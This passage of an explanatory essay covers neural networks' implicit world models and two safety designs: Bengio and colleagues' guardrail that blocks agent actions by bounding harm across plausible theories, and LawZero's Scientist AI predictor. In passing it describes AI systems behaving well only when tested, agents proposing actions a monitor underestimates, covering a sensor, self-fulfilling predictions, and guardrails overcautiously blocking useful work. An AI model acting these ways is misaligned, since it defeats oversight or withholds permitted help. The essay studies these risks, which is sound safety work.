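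An important part of this success came from what the researchers already knew. They limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, so the limit worked like a well-chosen prior. The sun's mass was also fixed, so the force depended only on position, which is simpler than the law in the original experiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network never outputs an equation, and that a probe can find only quantities someone has thought to look for.

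An ideal Bayesian learner would not necessarily do better. For one planet around one sun, Kepler's laws and Newton's law can give the same orbits, so such data would leave the learner's prior odds between them unchanged. They differ on what-if questions. If something stopped the planet, Newton's law implies that it would fall into the sun, while a rule for continuing the old ellipse would give the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that encode the force will cope better with situations far outside their training data.

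The testing method may also have contributed to the original failure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeats the test on our solar system and compares fine-tuning with a probe that leaves the network unchanged. The unchanged network's activations predicted the force well for most planets, with correlations above 0.85, but Venus and Uranus were exceptions. After fine-tuning, the correlation was near zero for the inner planets and about −0.9 for Jupiter, as if the Sun repelled Jupiter. Fine-tuning can apparently destroy the information it is meant to reveal. A Bayesian learner would not have this problem, because it doesn't overwrite old evidence when it receives a new kind of data.

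Vafa and colleagues reasonably reply that a probe may find many quantities in the same activations without showing which ones the network uses. Research on video generators faces the same difficulty. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that linear probes on a generator's activations can distinguish physically plausible videos from implausible ones, but warns that this does not show that the generator represents physical laws. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that video models reproduce such laws to varying degrees, and adds that a physically incorrect video doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the law.

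### The street map in a taxi model

The dispute over orbits resembles an earlier one about taxis. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using shortest or nearly shortest routes for some networks and random walks for others. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks produced were valid. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

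The researchers exposed the weakness by forcing detours, replacing some of the turns with random legal ones. The share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69% when 1% of the turns were replaced, and to 8% when 10% were. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, and 74% of its routes were still valid when three-quarters of the turns were random.

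According to a theorem in the same paper, a network that gives positive probability to exactly the legal next moves after every possible history has recovered all the rules about which sequences are legal, but one that is only nearly right may have recovered almost nothing. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep going until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, yet it keeps no record of the board.

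Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later found a good map inside the random-walk network. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also showed that the network uses this information. In 200 test cases, they changed the activations to encode a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the right turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

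The network still makes mistakes because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. When a ride is already long but still far from its destination, which was very rare in the training data, the signal for the current intersection weakens and other intersections interfere. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. So the strange map drawn from the network's routes was partly due to errors in tracking the current intersection, even though the network's internal map was fairly accurate.

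Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% and 17% of intersections with the same accuracy in the networks trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes. Yet both networks had produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and one had the same architecture as the random-walk network. Shortest routes seldom show what happens after an unusual turn, so a network can predict them well without tracking the exact position. Similarly, the shops predicted each other's prices perfectly but never learned what would happen after a price cut.

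The training task also matters. Compression, one of the 2024 measures, tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. A perfect map would score 1, and the random-walk network scored 0.50. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a network also trained to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71, although all the networks compared were equally good at choosing a legal next turn. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports improvements from predicting several turns at once.

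### Game boards and hidden processes

The best-known evidence that networks recover structure comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes could recover the board from the activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves, but later work found that simple linear probes are enough if they label each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

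The editing experiment is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the internal board affects the forecasts. But the legal moves depend on the board, so tracking it helps a network minimise its log loss. In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board and found that many of the incorrect boards they produced allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. These networks had apparently kept enough of the board to predict the next move, but not all of it.

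As with the taxi routes, the training data made a large difference. In the 2024 study, an Othello network trained on random synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) comes closer to Bayesian learning. It describes a transformer trained on symbols from a process that moves at random among three hidden states. An observer who knew how the process works could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state after any sequence of symbols. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Nearly the same fractal appeared in the network's activations when they were examined with a linear probe.

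So a network can learn to do something like Bayesian updating within a sequence, even though its training is not Bayesian. It updates an estimate of which hidden state the process is in, and that estimate affects its forecasts. Tracking the coins would not similarly help a network trained on the output of the sealed box to make forecasts.

### When similar forecasts imply similar representations

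Two networks trained on the same data may also end up with similar internals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study this for a class of networks that includes most language models. Such a network represents the input $x$ by a vector $f(x)$ and each possible output $y$ by a vector $g(y)$, and it gives $y$ the probability

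$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Suppose two networks with vectors of the same length give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output. Suppose also that one of them satisfies a diversity condition, meaning that the differences between its input vectors span the whole space, and so do the differences between its output vectors. Then the two networks' input vectors differ only by a change of coordinates, given by a single invertible matrix $A$ such that $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for every $x$.

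This conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities are close but not equal. Suppose two networks both give a picture a probability of 0.9999 of showing a truck. The first gives "ship" 0.00009 and "horse" 0.00001, and the second swaps these two values. The relative entropy between these forecasts is only about 0.0002 nats. But the first network's vector for the picture has to produce odds of nine to one for "ship" over "horse", and the second's has to produce the reverse. If this happens for many kinds of pictures, no change of coordinates will line up the two networks.

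Nielsen and colleagues prove that the relative entropy can be arbitrarily small while the representations stay far apart. In one series of constructed pairs, the relative entropy fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001, where 1 means a perfect match. They saw something similar in two training runs of an image classifier. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The runs had almost equal test losses, but their predictions for individual images differed considerably, so this example is weaker evidence than the proof.

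Stricter measures of closeness do give a guarantee. In the sequel, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues compare the networks' logits, the numbers $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before they are converted into probabilities. If the logits are close enough on average, the representations must be similar. A small relative entropy implies close logits if no output has a probability below some $\tau$, but the bound multiplies the relative entropy by $4(\ln \tau)^2/\tau$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes this factor at least 23 million. Training on the log loss therefore guarantees very little about a network's internal representations, although the 2025 experiments suggest that wider networks tend to become more alike anyway.

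These results concern only the last layer before the output, and they don't connect the representation to a mechanism. If the forecasts determine the last layer up to a change of coordinates, then two mechanisms that lead to the same forecasts also lead to the same last layer, up to such a change.

### Latent variables that two learners must share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask a related question about two Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latent variables. When can Alice be sure that she could calculate the value of her latent from the value of Bob's, whatever latent he uses?

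Wentworth and Lorell assume that the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know either person's latent. Under this assumption, Alice has her guarantee exactly when she could work out her latent from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both this condition and the independence assumption.

For example, two newspapers print the national lottery number, and each adds its own town's weather. If the weather in the two towns is unrelated, the lottery number is a natural latent, because it accounts for everything the papers have in common and anyone can read it in either one. Bob might use a more complicated latent, such as the lottery number plus the first town's weather, but it will always include Alice's number.

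The proof uses the fact that Bob can choose either observation as his latent. He can choose $X_1$ because once we know $X_1$, learning $X_2$ tells us nothing more about it, and he can choose $X_2$ for the same reason. So if Alice can calculate a latent from every latent Bob might choose, she can calculate it from either observation alone. Conversely, Bob's latent must contain any information that can be calculated from each observation, because otherwise it would not make the observations independent.

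Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. One example is the fair coin $X$ and the variable $Y$ that equals it nine times in ten. Someone who thinks that $X$ causes $Y$ can use $X$ as the latent, and someone who thinks that $Y$ causes $X$ can use $Y$. They assign the same probability to every pair of values, but neither can calculate the other's latent with certainty from their own.

The theorem also has an approximate version, which makes it more useful. Suppose Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost determines which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that any latent that makes the batches independent, including the coin's bias, determines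 the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents can explain why people, and perhaps AI systems, often arrive at the same concepts. This seems plausible for quantities such as temperature, which you can measure in any part of a gas, but not for the number of coins in the sealed box.

Even a natural latent leaves some what-if questions open. Both newspapers may get the lottery number from the lottery, or the second may copy it from the first. Alice and Bob can agree on the number and still disagree about what the second paper would print if somebody changed the number in the first.

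## A guardrail that bounds harm across plausible theories

A learner that cannot settle a what-if question can still work out the worst answer among the hypotheses it considers plausible. Bengio and colleagues, in the paper that contains the posterior stuck at 1/11, use this idea to design a guardrail for AI agents, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the chance of harm is too high. Their guardrail does not require the learner to have identified the true hypothesis.

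In his August 2024 blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio says he wants to check actions one at a time because tests before release cover only a sample of situations. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

In this design, a theory is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the data and a probability of harm to each possible action. Two theories can therefore be observationally equivalent but assign different probabilities of harm to the same action.

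Suppose a hospital's records fit two theories equally well, and no patient in them has taken a certain new drug. Under the first theory, the drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. Under the second, it harms 30% of them. If the learner gives the theories weights of 0.98 and 0.02, its average estimate of the risk is

$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.3 \approx 0.007.$$

A guardrail that uses this average and blocks anything above 1% would allow the drug. That would be a terrible mistake if the second theory is true, and more records of the same kind would never correct it.

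Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The others may outvote that member if the committee votes, but the highest estimate of harm that any member gives can't be lower than the right member's estimate. But a large committee will include some members with far-fetched theories, so the guardrail needs a rule for dropping members that is unlikely to drop the right one.

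### Independent data

When the data are independent draws and each theory on a countable list gives them a different distribution, Doob's theorem implies that the posterior converges to the true theory if that theory has positive prior weight.

For each theory $\tau$, let $w(\tau)$ be its posterior weight and $h(\tau)$ the probability of harm it gives to the proposed action. The guardrail finds the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $w(\tau)h(\tau)$ and uses $h(\tilde\tau)$ as its estimate. Once the true theory $\tau^*$ has the largest weight,

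$$w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\geq\; w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\geq\; w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The first inequality holds because no theory has more weight than the truth, and the second because no theory has a larger product than $\tilde\tau$. Dividing by $w(\tau^*)$ shows that the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

This bound is of limited use because, by the time it applies, the theory with the most weight is the true one, and the guardrail could simply use that theory's estimate. We also can't tell from the bound when it starts to apply. And it doesn't cover the drug, because both theories give the records the same distribution. The product rule happens to work there. It selects the second theory, since 0.02 × 0.3 is larger than 0.98 × 0.001, and gives a risk of 30%. But if the second theory had a weight of 0.003, the rule would select the first theory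 and allow the drug, however many records came in.

### A floor under the truth's weight

For data that can depend on their own past, the guardrail relies on the bound from the stuck-posterior example, which limits how far the truth's weight is likely to fall. To prove it, let $W_n$ be the inverse of the truth's posterior weight after $n$ symbols. By Bayes' rule, seeing the symbol $a$ multiplies the truth's weight by $\mu(a \mid x_{1:n})/\xi(a \mid x_{1:n})$, so it multiplies $W_n$ by the inverse of this ratio. If the data come from $\mu$, the expected next value is

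$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}] = \sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x_{1:n})>0} \mu(a \mid x_{1:n})\,\frac{\xi(a \mid x_{1:n})}{\mu(a \mid x_{1:n})}\,W_n = W_n \sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x_{1:n})>0} \xi(a \mid x_{1:n}) \;\leq\; W_n.$$

The last step holds because the learner's forecasts for all possible symbols add up to 1. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

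The expected value falls only when the learner gives some probability to a symbol that the truth rules out. For example, a learner might consider a two-headed coin and a fair coin equally likely. If the coin has two heads, the first toss must land heads, which lowers $W$ from 2 to 1.5.

The second half of the proof is Ville's inequality, from 1939. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes it as an extension of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share whose price is $W$. Since the price never rises on average, nobody can expect to profit from holding the share. Suppose someone buys it for $W_0$ and sells it if the price ever reaches $W_0/\delta$. If this happened with probability greater than $\delta$, the buyer would receive more than $W_0$ on average and so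 would expect a profit. The probability is therefore at most $\delta$. In terms of the posterior, this means that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$w_\mu(x_{1:n}) \geq \delta\, w_\mu \quad \text{for every } n.$$

Statisticians use the same fact to measure uncertainty while data are still arriving. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) draw balls one at a time from an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls. They keep every possible number of green balls whose posterior weight is still more than 5% of its prior weight. With probability at least 95%, the true number never leaves this set. In one run, 61 draws were enough to conclude that most of the balls were green. The guarantee holds for any prior that gives every number some weight, and a badly chosen prior only makes the set wider.

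### Acting on the most pessimistic theory

For data of this general kind, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then estimates an action's probability of harm as the highest probability under any theory it keeps.

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the truth's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The floor implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the truth's weight always stays above $\alpha$. Since the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, this keeps the truth in the set, so the highest estimate in the set can't be lower than the truth's. $\delta$ bounds the total chance of an underestimate over the guardrail's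 whole lifetime and across every action an agent might propose.

For the drug, suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and the designer wants protection even if the second theory is true. Then $\alpha$ must be below $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$. The second theory has a weight of 0.02, so it stays in the set. The guardrail therefore estimates the risk at 30% and blocks the drug.

The guardrail can do this without any data about the drug, because a theory that stays in the set keeps all its predictions, including those about actions nobody has tried. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no such protection because it covers only the probabilities of events in the observed sequence. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that all the hypotheses in a similar set of front-runners eventually merge with the truth. But they merge only on the observed sequence, so they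 can disagree about the drug forever. The guardrail leaves this disagreement unresolved and uses the worse prediction.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require a set of plausible theories. This bound is the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, divided by $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight. For the drug, it is 0.006/0.001 = 6, which is useless as an upper limit because no probability exceeds 1. They therefore prefer the bound based on the set, although they note that the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

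### Choosing the threshold

The main difficulty is that $\alpha$ depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which the designer doesn't know. With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. All 1,024 theories start in the set, and each stays until its weight falls below about 1/20,000 of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it.

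With a prior like Solomonoff's, $\alpha$ must be far smaller, below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$ if the true theory takes 100 bits to describe. Another theory could copy the truth but add that pressing a certain untried button causes a disaster. If the addition takes 30 bits, this theory starts with about a billionth of the truth's weight and keeps that ratio as long as nobody presses the button. Once the truth has gained most of the weight, a billionth of it is still far above the threshold, so the guardrail will never allow anyone to press the button.

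A designer could avoid guessing the true theory's prior weight by comparing each theory's posterior weight with its own prior weight, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas do. But this would keep every theory that the data hadn't counted against, however far-fetched. An infinite list could contain infinitely many such theories, whereas the set defined by $\alpha$ is always finite.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced the ranking rule in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where they used it for a program that learns to imitate a person. They recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true theory, but say they can't offer general guidance on estimating that weight.

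One of their examples suggests that a program can use a tiny $\alpha$ without asking for help too often. The program learns to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's three fussy clients by watching an employee do it. It considers 531,441 theories about how the employee chooses, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. It makes each possible recommendation with the lowest probability that any theory in its set gives. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the program asks the employee to choose with the remaining probability. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 times, and no client left the agency in any of 20 runs. Their general limit on how much the program asks is far looser, growing as $1/\alpha^3$ and exceeding $10^{50}$ in this example.

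The program does well partly because each of the employee's choices is evidence about the theories that matter for the next choice, and partly because it can ask for help. Where theories keep disagreeing, the same caution can prevent any action. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that in an extreme case, this kind of imitator could give every outcome a probability of zero. A guardrail in that position would block every action.

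### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten possible features each arm has, but it can't see the list of features that count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features on that list, and each reward also includes normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists, all equally likely at first, and each corresponds to a theory.

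The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, which is set at the expected value of the best arm's average reward, about 4.1. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which Bengio and colleagues chose to represent a conflict between profit and safety. The agent picks arms at random but favours those from which it expects higher rewards. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes, which counts as a death, or if the guardrail blocks every arm.

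They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and varied the threshold $C$, the highest estimate of harm at which a guardrail allows an action.

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability (an unrealistic benchmark) | Almost none when $C$ is small, many when $C = 0.1$ | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | None when $C$ is small, many when $C$ is larger | Generally lower than the benchmark |
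| Theory with the largest product | Few | Low |
| Worst theory in the set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low |
| Worst theory in the set, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
| Worst theory in the set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Many | Higher up to a point, then limited by early deaths |

Even the benchmark often fails at $C = 0.1$, because small risks add up. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, about 93% of full-length episodes would include one. $C$ limits only the risk of each action, so a designer who cares about the total risk has to choose a much smaller value.

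A low $\alpha$ makes the guardrail extremely cautious from the start. Before the agent has seen any rewards, the set includes the theory that all ten features increase the reward. Under this theory, an arm with three or more features has more than a 10% chance of exploding, so with $C = 0.1$ only arms with at most two features are allowed. More than half of episodes have no such arm, so they end before the agent acts.

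An episode of 25 steps usually provides too little evidence for the guardrail to reject a theory that is wrong about a single feature. Such a theory's reward predictions are off by 1 for about half of the arms, and a full episode typically produces odds of only about 500 to 1 against it. The guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$ requires the guardrail to keep the theory until the odds reach about 20,000 to 1.

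In this game, the guardrail is useful only at values of $\alpha$ above 1/1,024, where the theorem guarantees nothing because its lower bound on the probability of keeping the truth is negative. In a separate test without blocking or explosions, the guardrail's estimates at larger $\alpha$ were too high, and therefore safe, much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an action's true chance of harm was 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually made the estimate too low. The overall rate of safe estimates was high because the guardrail overestimated the risk of safer actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

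The game also favours the average. The simulation draws the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the average is right about how often explosions happen. Since harm depends only on rewards, any two lists that predict the same rewards for every arm also predict the same explosions. The game therefore has no counterpart to the drug example, where theories that fit the data equally well predict different harms, so it fairly tests the drawbacks of pessimism but not its main advantage.

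### Harm and the record of harm

Theories can also disagree about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues hope that designers will eventually be able to describe harm in ordinary language, with different theories representing different readings of the description. They consider two theories that differ only in their reading. Under the intended reading, the data show harm when it has occurred, and under the other, when somebody or something has recorded it.

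For example, a sensor at a chemical plant logs leaks. As long as it works, the log shows a leak exactly when there is one, so the two theories give every entry the same probability. Their odds stay at the prior odds, even after a million correct entries, so the data never favour the intended meaning.

If the sensor fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose gas leaks while something covers the sensor, so the log shows no leak. If the intended theory gave this entry a probability of 0.01 and the other theory gave it 0.99, the odds shift against the intended theory by a factor of 99. The learner has updated correctly, because the log accurately shows what the sensor recorded.

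The guardrail can still help before the first failure. While the sensor works, the data are consistent with either theory being true, so the floor applies to both. For a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to be in the set. If the intended theory counts covering the sensor as harmful, the guardrail will block an agent that proposes to do it. This protection depends on the sensor never failing for some other reason, since a few wrong entries could remove the intended theory from the set.

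### What remains to be solved

Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems. A guardrail that blocks the drug also prevents the trials that could show it to be safe. If the first theory is true, patients will never get a useful drug, much as the agent in the earlier example never tried option B.

They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's paper. The agent in that paper considers the most probable hypotheses that together cover a fixed share of its posterior, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across them. When it estimates that the mentor might do considerably better, it lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero.

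If a doctor acting as the mentor gave the drug to nine patients without serious harm, the second theory's weight would fall from 0.02 to about 0.0008, and a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.0009$ would drop the theory. But if the second theory were true, the doctor would almost certainly cause serious harm to at least one of the nine. A more cautious doctor would never prescribe the drug, so the guardrail would keep blocking it.

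Computation is the next obstacle. The slot machine has only 1,024 theories, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate it. A further search would have to find the most pessimistic plausible theory every time the agent proposed an action. Bengio argues that more computing power can bring the network's estimates closer to the true posterior without more data. But the network will make errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

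When Bengio and colleagues announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one co-author agreed that obtaining the Bayesian learner is probably the hard part. They described the aim as a safety case that involves proofs, rather than a formal proof of safety.

Guardrails for today's language-model agents face similar problems, though they don't calculate posteriors. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) finds that relying more on a model's predictions of an action's effects doesn't steadily improve safety. The benefit varies between models and environments, and the checks can make agents much more expensive to run and stop them from completing their tasks.

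The guarantee also requires the truth to have positive prior weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider this unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They hope that a close approximation will be good enough. For forecasts it often is, as with a coin whose exact bias has no weight but whose neighbours do. For what-if questions, a theory can match the truth perfectly on every hospital record and still be wrong about the drug. If the learner's list had included only the first theory, the guardrail would have estimated the risk at one in 1,000, whatever the truth was. (For their later Scientist AI predictor, Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior instead of the truth.)

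Bengio and colleagues would like to replace complete theories with partial ones, like the stories people tell before taking a risk about what could go wrong. The prior would then not need to give weight to a theory that is right about everything. They have not yet proved a bound for partial theories.

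## LawZero's Scientist AI predictor

A guardrail that relies on posterior weights needs a learner that can estimate them for realistic questions. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build such a learner. He outlined the plan, called Scientist AI, in a 2025 proposal. Bengio and colleagues describe Scientist AI's main component, the predictor, mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

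The predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and getting the answer 0.05. A language model instead gives probabilities for the next word, so they reflect what people would write about the weather.

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers approximate the Bayesian posterior and don't depend on the effects they might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the posterior can be wrong. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for training such a predictor but doesn't give a finished method.

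### Keeping claims apart from facts

Before training, a program rewrites all the data as true statements. It records measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations as facts. It records nearly everything else as a communication act, a statement of who claimed what, where and when. For instance, "The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is a true statement, although the FAQ's claim is false.

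The claim becomes a latent variable. Whenever the predictor has to explain why somebody asserted X, a second network, the Explainer, must list "X is true" among the possible reasons, along with alternatives such as the speaker's motives. The predictor must then assign X a probability, even in fields where the data contain few established facts.

Suppose the predictor initially gives a probability of 0.5 that a bridge is closed, and then three people say that it is. Each person would say so with probability 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open. If they checked independently, the odds that it is closed are 64 to 1. If all three copied one person who had checked, the odds are only 4 to 1. If the predictor initially considers copying and independent checking equally likely, it gives a probability of about 0.86 that the bridge is closed.

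The predictor is also meant to be non-agentic, meaning that it has no goals of its own. If training rewarded it for the effects of its answers, it could learn to make its predictions come true. LawZero compares this danger to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. To avoid this incentive, LawZero scores the predictor only on a fixed dataset. The predictor can still answer questions about the consequences of an action.

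A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

### Three gaps between an answer and the truth

Let $Q$ be the trained network, $P_n$ the exact posterior after $n$ records, and $P_\infty$ its limit as records accumulate. An answer can be wrong because of a gap between $Q$ and $P_n$, between $P_n$ and $P_\infty$, or between $P_\infty$ and the truth.

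Suppose the sealed box contains two fair coins. A learner starts with a weight of 0.6 on one fair coin, 0.2 on two fair coins and 0.2 on a single coin with bias 0.52. It then sees 1,000 bits, exactly half of them 1s. An imperfectly trained network might give these answers:

| | Probability of two coins | What would close the gap to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Network, $Q$ | 0.30 | More computation |
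| Posterior after 1,000 bits, $P_n$ | 0.225 | More printed bits |
| Limit of the posterior, $P_\infty$ | 0.25 | Evidence of another kind, such as opening the box |
| Truth | 1 | |

More computation would move the network's answer from 0.30 to 0.225, which is further from the truth, so the network was closer only by luck. More bits would rule out the biased coin, but the probability of two coins would still be at most 0.25 in the limit.

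The 2025 proposal treats the first gap as purely a matter of computing power, because nothing else limits how many synthetic examples the network can train on. These examples come from the system's own theories, so they bring the network closer to the posterior without adding evidence about the world.

Tests of current language models give some idea of the first gap, although these models had no such training. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) checks whether a model's direct answer to a question matches the answer that its other probabilities imply.

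For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to the source's latest claim being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Together, these imply a probability of 0.78 that the claim is true. If the model gives 0.70 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

The two most coherent of seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average inconsistencies of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Three others had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate. But even when a model's answers were nearly consistent, its direct answer differed from the correct probability by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model. A network can therefore give coherent answers without having reached the right posterior,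 although incoherent answers do show that it hasn't reached one.

### One best answer for each prior and dataset

Bengio and colleagues require a training loss $J$ that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. The posterior itself is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = \frac{P_0(y, x, D_n)}{P_0(x, D_n)},$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ the dataset. This gives each question exactly one best answer, unless the denominator is zero. If a question assumes something impossible, any answer fits, so the 2025 proposal would have the system reject such questions.

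When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, ordinary training often lets a network adopt either without penalty. Bengio worries that a hidden goal could influence which one it adopts. A network trained towards the posterior has to average over both explanations instead.

But the best answer is unique only for a given prior and dataset. Two designers who give the one-coin box different prior weights will train their predictors towards different answers about the glued coin, and both predictors can have zero loss. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours short descriptions, but a description's length depends on the language, and the 2025 proposal doesn't specify which language to use.

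That proposal also relies on the prior to suppress theories that contain a hidden agenda. Instructions for the agenda would make a theory longer and so reduce its prior weight. Bengio adds that such a theory would probably predict the data less well, partly because planning uses computation. This second penalty seems weaker for an agenda that affects nothing in the existing data, since the exact posterior odds between the theory with the agenda and the same theory without it would then equal the prior odds.

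Predictions that influence their own outcomes can also have more than one correct answer. Suppose depositors will empty a bank if the predictor puts the bank's chance of failure above 50%. The bank would then fail with probability 0.95, and otherwise with probability 0.05. Either number would be accurate if released. The posterior gives a probability of failure for each number the predictor might release, and the scaffold has to choose between the two accurate numbers by explicit rules, for example by preferring the less harmful one.

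The training data predate the predictor's deployment, so questions about the effects of releasing an answer are what-if questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small experiments in which predictions influence outcomes. These would help, but the predictor would still have to generalise from them to a case like a bank run.

### What the premises cover

In the 2026 paper, a hypothesis is a causal model, a program that supplies an equation for every variable. The first premise is that at least one model in the class is correct, meaning that it reproduces all the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues defend this premise on the grounds that the class includes everything expressible in language, mathematics or computer code. The prior gives every model positive weight, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to the exact posterior, and its forecasts merge with the true probabilities.

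This premise doesn't make the correct model the only one that fits. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds, which is indistinguishable from one in which the pounds cause the kilograms. On paper, doubling the number of pounds without directly changing anything else would leave the number of kilograms the same under the first model and double it under the second. Nobody can perform this intervention, because both numbers describe the same mass, so confusing the two models is harmless. But somebody can glue a coin, so confusing the one-coin and two-coin boxes can cause harm.

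The second premise is that the data become as informative about the causal model $W$ as anything observable could be:

$$I(D_n; W) \to I(\mathcal{O}; W).$$

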